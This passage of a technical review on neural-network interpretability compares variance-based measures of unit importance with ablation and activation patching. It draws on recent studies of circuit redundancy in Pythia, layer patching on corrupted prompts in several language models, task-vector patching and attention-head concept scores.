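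The kind of redundancy also changes with depth. In early layers, 28–48% of channels could be predicted nearly as well from a single peer as from all their peers combined. In the deepest layers, 67–78% of channels needed at least ten peers to be predicted that well. Ablating channels in pairs might therefore expose redundancy near the input but would miss most of it near the output.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

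Redundancy also affects searches for a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. In the network with two identical units and a sign readout, a search that deletes units one at a time, as long as the behaviour stays the same, will delete one unit and then have to keep the other. Which unit remains depends only on the order of the search, and either result is correct.

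Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words by copying the word that came next the first time. The prompts came from four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four. To find each circuit, the researchers used a search that deleted a connection between attention heads or MLP blocks whenever this changed the output by less than a set amount. They ran it three times for each model and condition, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

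In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections found for a frequency band appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits performed about as well on another run's prompts as on their own, with average accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

Differences between frequency bands were just as unimportant. Connections that the search found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Copying activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another made these models' output follow the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

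Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons for the variation. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent pathways for the task. They consider the first two established. Testing the third would require ablating several circuits together.

If these results also hold for neurons, there may be no unique set of causal units to compare with the variance ranking. This problem applies only to choosing which small set of units is enough. Once the researcher fixes the replacement, the inputs and the score, the effect of ablating a single unit and that unit's ablation Shapley credit still have definite values. Exact substitutes tie under these measures, as they do under variance shares.

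The runs also disagreed more about connections than about components. The connections common to all conditions linked 64–91% of the components in the circuits. Keeping every outgoing connection of those components, instead of only the common ones, raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking of whole heads and blocks would probably be more stable than the lists of connections.

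### Which disagreements redundancy explains

Redundancy can explain why ablating a unit alone does little damage even when the unit has a high variance share. If redundancy is the reason, ablating the unit together with its substitutes should do more damage than the total from ablating each one separately.

In the four-unit network, unit h1 = 3A fails this test because the output does not depend on h1. Unit h4 = 5 + 0.2A passes because it shares the signal A with h2, and its ablation Shapley credit of 0.24 is well above its mean-ablation score of 0.04. That credit is still far below those of h2 and h3, so redundancy explains only a small part of h4's low causal rank, which is mostly due to how little h4 varies.

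Some of the earlier evidence against activity measures already accounts for redundancy. Fakhar and colleagues deleted nodes in many combinations, and Ranadive and colleagues removed class-selective channels cumulatively. In most of ResNet-50, removing selective channels did less harm than removing random ones. Redundancy among the selective channels cannot explain this result because they were removed cumulatively, but less selective channels may have carried the same information.

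A unit with a low share of a factor can still have a large effect when ablated. This can happen because the unit has a large readout weight, has a constant activation level that zero ablation removes, or controls how later layers use another unit's signal. Redundancy does not explain these cases, because a substitute unit reduces the damage from an ablation.

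## Evidence from language models with corrupted inputs

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that fail on corrupted prompts. They measured how far the corruption moved the activations at each layer, and how often the model succeeded after they patched the original activations back in. In the two models where patching was reliable, the layers whose activations moved most tended to be those where patching helped least.

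### Movement and recovery in five models

The models were Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers corrupted school maths problems in six ways, one at a time: typos, text-scanning errors, spacing changes, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like substitutions, and words replaced with homophones.

In a transformer, the state at a layer is the running sum of everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks have written so far. Labiosa and colleagues averaged this state over the positions in the prompt and compared the clean and corrupted versions:

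movement at a layer = 1 − cos(clean state, corrupted state)

The result is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

For patching, they took problems that a model solved when clean but not when corrupted. They ran the corrupted version with the clean state inserted at one layer and recorded how often the model succeeded. As a reliability check, they also restored all layers at once, and a model passed if this repaired at least 80% of its failures. The table gives the check's result and the rank correlation, across layers, between movement and recovery from single-layer patching.

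| Model | Failures repaired by restoring all layers | Correlation of movement and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | −0.881 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.752 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.025 |

Labiosa and colleagues set Gemma-2-9B aside because it failed the check, and they conjecture that unreliable patching caused its positive correlation. This is reasonable, since a patch that leaves 40% of failures in place even when applied to every layer is a poor guide to where restoration works. But the same rule excludes Mistral, and they still mention that its correlation agrees in direction. Of the three excluded models, one has a clearly negative correlation, one is near zero and one is positive, so together they don't consistently support either side.

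A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed with 85%. Restoring a single layer repaired an average of 73% of its failures when the layer was in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. Inserting random activations also repaired 20.5%, so some of the recovery did not depend on the clean state. The researchers use this model only as a consistency check.

### Opposite trends with depth

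If one quantity rises steadily through the layers and another falls steadily, their rank correlation is −1, whatever the reason for either trend. Llama-3 seems close to this case, because its movement grows towards the output, while patching works best at layer 1 and stays effective only through layer 8.

Recovery may fall with depth simply because of how patching works. Inserting a clean state lets all later layers compute from uncorrupted information. But as the model generates its answer, attention heads in every layer attend to the prompt, and those before the patched layer still receive corrupted information. If the patch covers the whole prompt, patching at a later layer leaves more layers exposed to that corrupted information. Recovery would then decline with depth even if no layer had a special role in handling corrupted text.

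The trend also depends on which positions the experimenter patches. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching one position at a time in a task where the model must repeat the subject of an earlier sentence. Patching was effective at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Restoring only the final position of a corrupted prompt might therefore work best in late layers, which would reverse the trend.

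Phi-3.5 is harder to explain because it has the most negative correlation of all the models between movement and patching effect, even though both curves fall and should therefore correlate positively. Labiosa and colleagues describe its movement as large in the early layers and then partly absorbed, ending 34–60% below its starting value. Patching also works best early, at layers 1–8.

A brief spike in movement at the start would resolve the conflict. In an invented example, movement is 0.035 at layer 0, drops to 0.016 at layer 1, and then rises steadily to 0.019 at layer 31. The last value is 46% below the first, and a straight line fitted to all 32 values slopes slightly downwards, so this profile meets both of the researchers' criteria for models like Phi-3.5. If recovery falls steadily from layer 0 to layer 31, its rank correlation with movement is −0.82, because movement rises from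 layer 1 onwards. Opposite trends could therefore produce the result in both models. Removing the trend with depth from both movement and recovery before correlating them would test this explanation.

The sample is also very small. Because neighbouring layers have similar values, Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model provides the equivalent of only 3 to 5 independent layers. They report p-values below 0.001 for both models, using a method that resamples blocks of five neighbouring layers. But a perfect correlation in either direction arises by chance once in 60 times with five independent observations, and once in three times with three. The reported p-values therefore look much too small, and resampling blocks does not remove a trend that runs through the whole network.

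Depth may also account for a mismatch in reward models, which are language models trained to give a response a single score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the direct contribution of each attention and MLP block to that score with the effect of swapping the block's activations between a preferred and a rejected response. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one of the two models tested and −0.027 in the other, over about 695 response pairs each.

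The difference between the two responses' scores reached half its final size at 90–93% of the network's depth in the model with the more negative correlation, and at 64–78% in the other. In the first model, large direct contributions must therefore come mostly from late blocks, whereas patching also includes the effects early blocks have through later ones. This fits an explanation based on depth, but two models are too few to establish it.

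### Why layer movement is not a variance share

For small changes, the cosine measure is approximately

|change perpendicular to the clean state|² / (2 · |clean state|²)

This measure resembles Jansen's identity but uses the squared length of the state in place of the variance. The squared length includes the state's constant part, which the variance excludes, so a layer with a large constant part will seem insensitive to the corruption even if the corruption causes most of its variation. The measure also combines all the units in a layer, so a few units with large activations can dominate it.

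In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, homophones caused 35–40% less movement at the last layer than at the first, while most other corruptions caused at most about 5% less. The layers that count as sensitive can therefore depend on the input factor. Each prompt contained only one kind of corruption, so the experiment cannot show whether, for example, typos have more effect in text with swapped case.

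Some of the movement in late layers may also be a result of the failure rather than a cause. In Phi-3.5, for most types of corruption, movement barely distinguished the problems the model failed from those it still solved until after layer 14. Movement distinguished them best at layers 28–32, by which point the model may already be producing a wrong answer.

Labiosa and colleagues also trained small adapters to compensate for the corruption by adjusting the attention weights in about five neighbouring layers. They conclude that adapters work worst in the layers their measurements point to. Their figures for Phi-3.5 are less clear-cut. Adapters at layers 0–4 and 5–9, where patching worked best, lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points, while an adapter at layers 10–14 lowered it by 5.3. In the three models with usable results, only adapters in late layers did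 no harm, and they gained at most 1.1 points. An adapter has to learn a correction and applies it to clean prompts as well, whereas patching inserts the exact clean state, so the two may work best in different layers.

### Task information that a model does not need

Comparing positions within one layer avoids the problem of depth. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a task, such as putting a word into capitals, followed by a new item. They trained a classifier to identify which of eight tasks the examples showed from the model's state at a single position. The classifier was 100% accurate at the last token of the last example from layer 4 onwards.

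The classifier assigns each state to the task whose average state is nearest. High accuracy therefore means the task averages lie far apart compared with the scatter around them. This is similar to the task having a large first-order share, but for a whole state rather than one neuron.

Cheng and Zhang then replaced the state at that position with its average from prompts for a different task. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of the 28 layers they patched. Setting the state to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%.

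The classifier was at most 83% accurate at the new item's first token, but adding noise there in layers 0–14 reduced the model's accuracy by 53–100%. The same noise at the last example's token did not reduce its accuracy. Ranking the two positions by how well the classifier can identify the task from them therefore reverses their order of causal importance.

Redundancy explains much of the mismatch. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the states at all the example tokens in layer 8, the model capitalised a word instead of repeating it in 96% of 50 trials. In a test on three pairs of tasks, they varied how many of the roughly 19 tokens in the examples' answers they replaced. Replacing up to seven had almost no effect, replacing ten changed the task in 10% of trials, and replacing all of them changed it in 90%.

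The model did not need the position they zeroed, which counts against their interpretation of this threshold as low redundancy, with every position supplying necessary information. The results look more like those for several copies of a unit with a sign readout, where the unchanged copies outweigh the changed ones and determine the sign.

The experiment has two further limits. Across all 56 pairs of tasks, replacing every answer token changed the task in only 16.7% of trials on average, so for most pairs, failing to change the task by altering a single position is weak evidence about that position. The answers also make the tasks easy to distinguish, for example when they contain a word in capitals or a digit, so the classifier may partly be recognising the token itself.

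### Credit that remains when the task is removed

Early parts of a network can receive high credit for an answer whether or not the prompt contains the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, calculate credit from a single run by passing it backwards from the answer. At each step, they divide it among earlier components according to how much each contributed. They apply this to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and compare each prompt with a matched control in which no name repeats.

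The table shows six of the ten heads they list for one step of the task, the step where certain heads receive the signal that a name has appeared twice. Credit is a percentage of all credit passed back at that step, and the last column is the value for the task prompt minus the value for the control. Layers and heads are numbered from 0. "Known circuit" refers to heads that an earlier study identified by patching.

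| Head | In known circuit | Name repeats | No name repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 11 | No | 13.86 | 14.40 | −0.54 |
| Layer 0, head 10 | Yes | 12.09 | 9.08 | 3.01 |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Yes | 10.82 | 14.65 | −3.83 |
| Layer 1, head 8 | No | 6.15 | 7.71 | −1.56 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Yes | 4.39 | 0.21 | 4.18 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Yes | 3.01 | 0.25 | 2.76 |

Without the controls, heads in layer 0 receive the most credit. After the controls are subtracted, head 0 in layer 3 ranks first. Only three of the ten heads have a positive difference, and all three belong to the known circuit. The result is less decisive for the step that feeds the heads that output the name. A circuit head again has the largest difference, 0.86 points, but heads outside the circuit reach 0.73.

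Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a constant term, which fits Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that the first MLP block affects the same task mainly through its constant level. Zero-ablating such components could still have a large effect, as it does for h4 in the four-unit network, so their high credit is not necessarily a mistake.

Variance shares largely avoid this problem because they leave out constant contributions. Comparing the task prompts with the controls is a simple experiment with one input factor, whether a name repeats. The result is therefore evidence against judging importance from only one kind of prompt, and it gives some support to measuring how activity changes with a controlled factor.

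Chen and colleagues also found close agreement between a score from ordinary runs and the effects of ablation. In five Pythia models, they scored each component by how strongly its output acts on the weights of later layers. They then removed that output from the inputs to later attention or MLP blocks and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within layers, the average rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.72 and 0.96.

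The score includes the later weights, which variance shares omit, and the score and deletion both reflect a component's constant output. The score and deletion therefore measure nearly the same quantity, and their agreement fits the view that matched measures should agree. The correlations may be somewhat high because the researchers picked five components per layer to cover the range of scores, which usually gives a clearer ranking than picking at random.

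### Varying concept and format together

No published study of language models appears to make the full neuron-by-neuron comparison. Apart from the subject and relation experiment on whole blocks, the closest is *Causality ≠ Invariance*, in which Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied attention heads. They combined seven concepts, such as "opposite of" and "plural of", with three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They used 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in total.

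They scored every head in two ways:

- For the concept score, they compared the head's output on every pair of prompts and calculated how well the similarities matched whether the two prompts shared a concept, regardless of format.
- For the patching score, they corrupted the examples in a prompt so that the word pairs no longer followed a rule. They then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

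The two scores were high in similar layers, but their top-ranked heads mostly differed. In four models, the top 20 heads by each score had between zero and four in common, and the top 100 had between 6 and 39. These models have 784 to 5,120 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about 2 to 13. The overlap in the top 100 is small but roughly three to seven times what chance would give, perhaps partly because both lists draw on the same layers.

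Here variance-based attribution and ablation agree on the layers but mostly disagree on the heads within them, whereas Labiosa and colleagues found disagreement on the layers. Either result for layers is therefore weak evidence about the ranking of units inside them.

Interactions between concept and format may explain much of the mismatch between the heads with high concept scores and those with high patching scores. The concept score favours heads that respond to a concept in the same way in every format, much as a first-order share does. The heads with high patching scores also encode concepts, but differently in each format. Their combined outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open questions and multiple choice. A total share would include this format-dependent response and might agree better with patching.

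Opiełka and colleagues did not divide any head's variance, so their results cannot confirm this. Their corrupted prompts also remove the rule instead of swapping one concept for another. The patching score therefore measures how much a head helps the model follow a rule at all, while the concept score measures how consistently the head distinguishes between rules.
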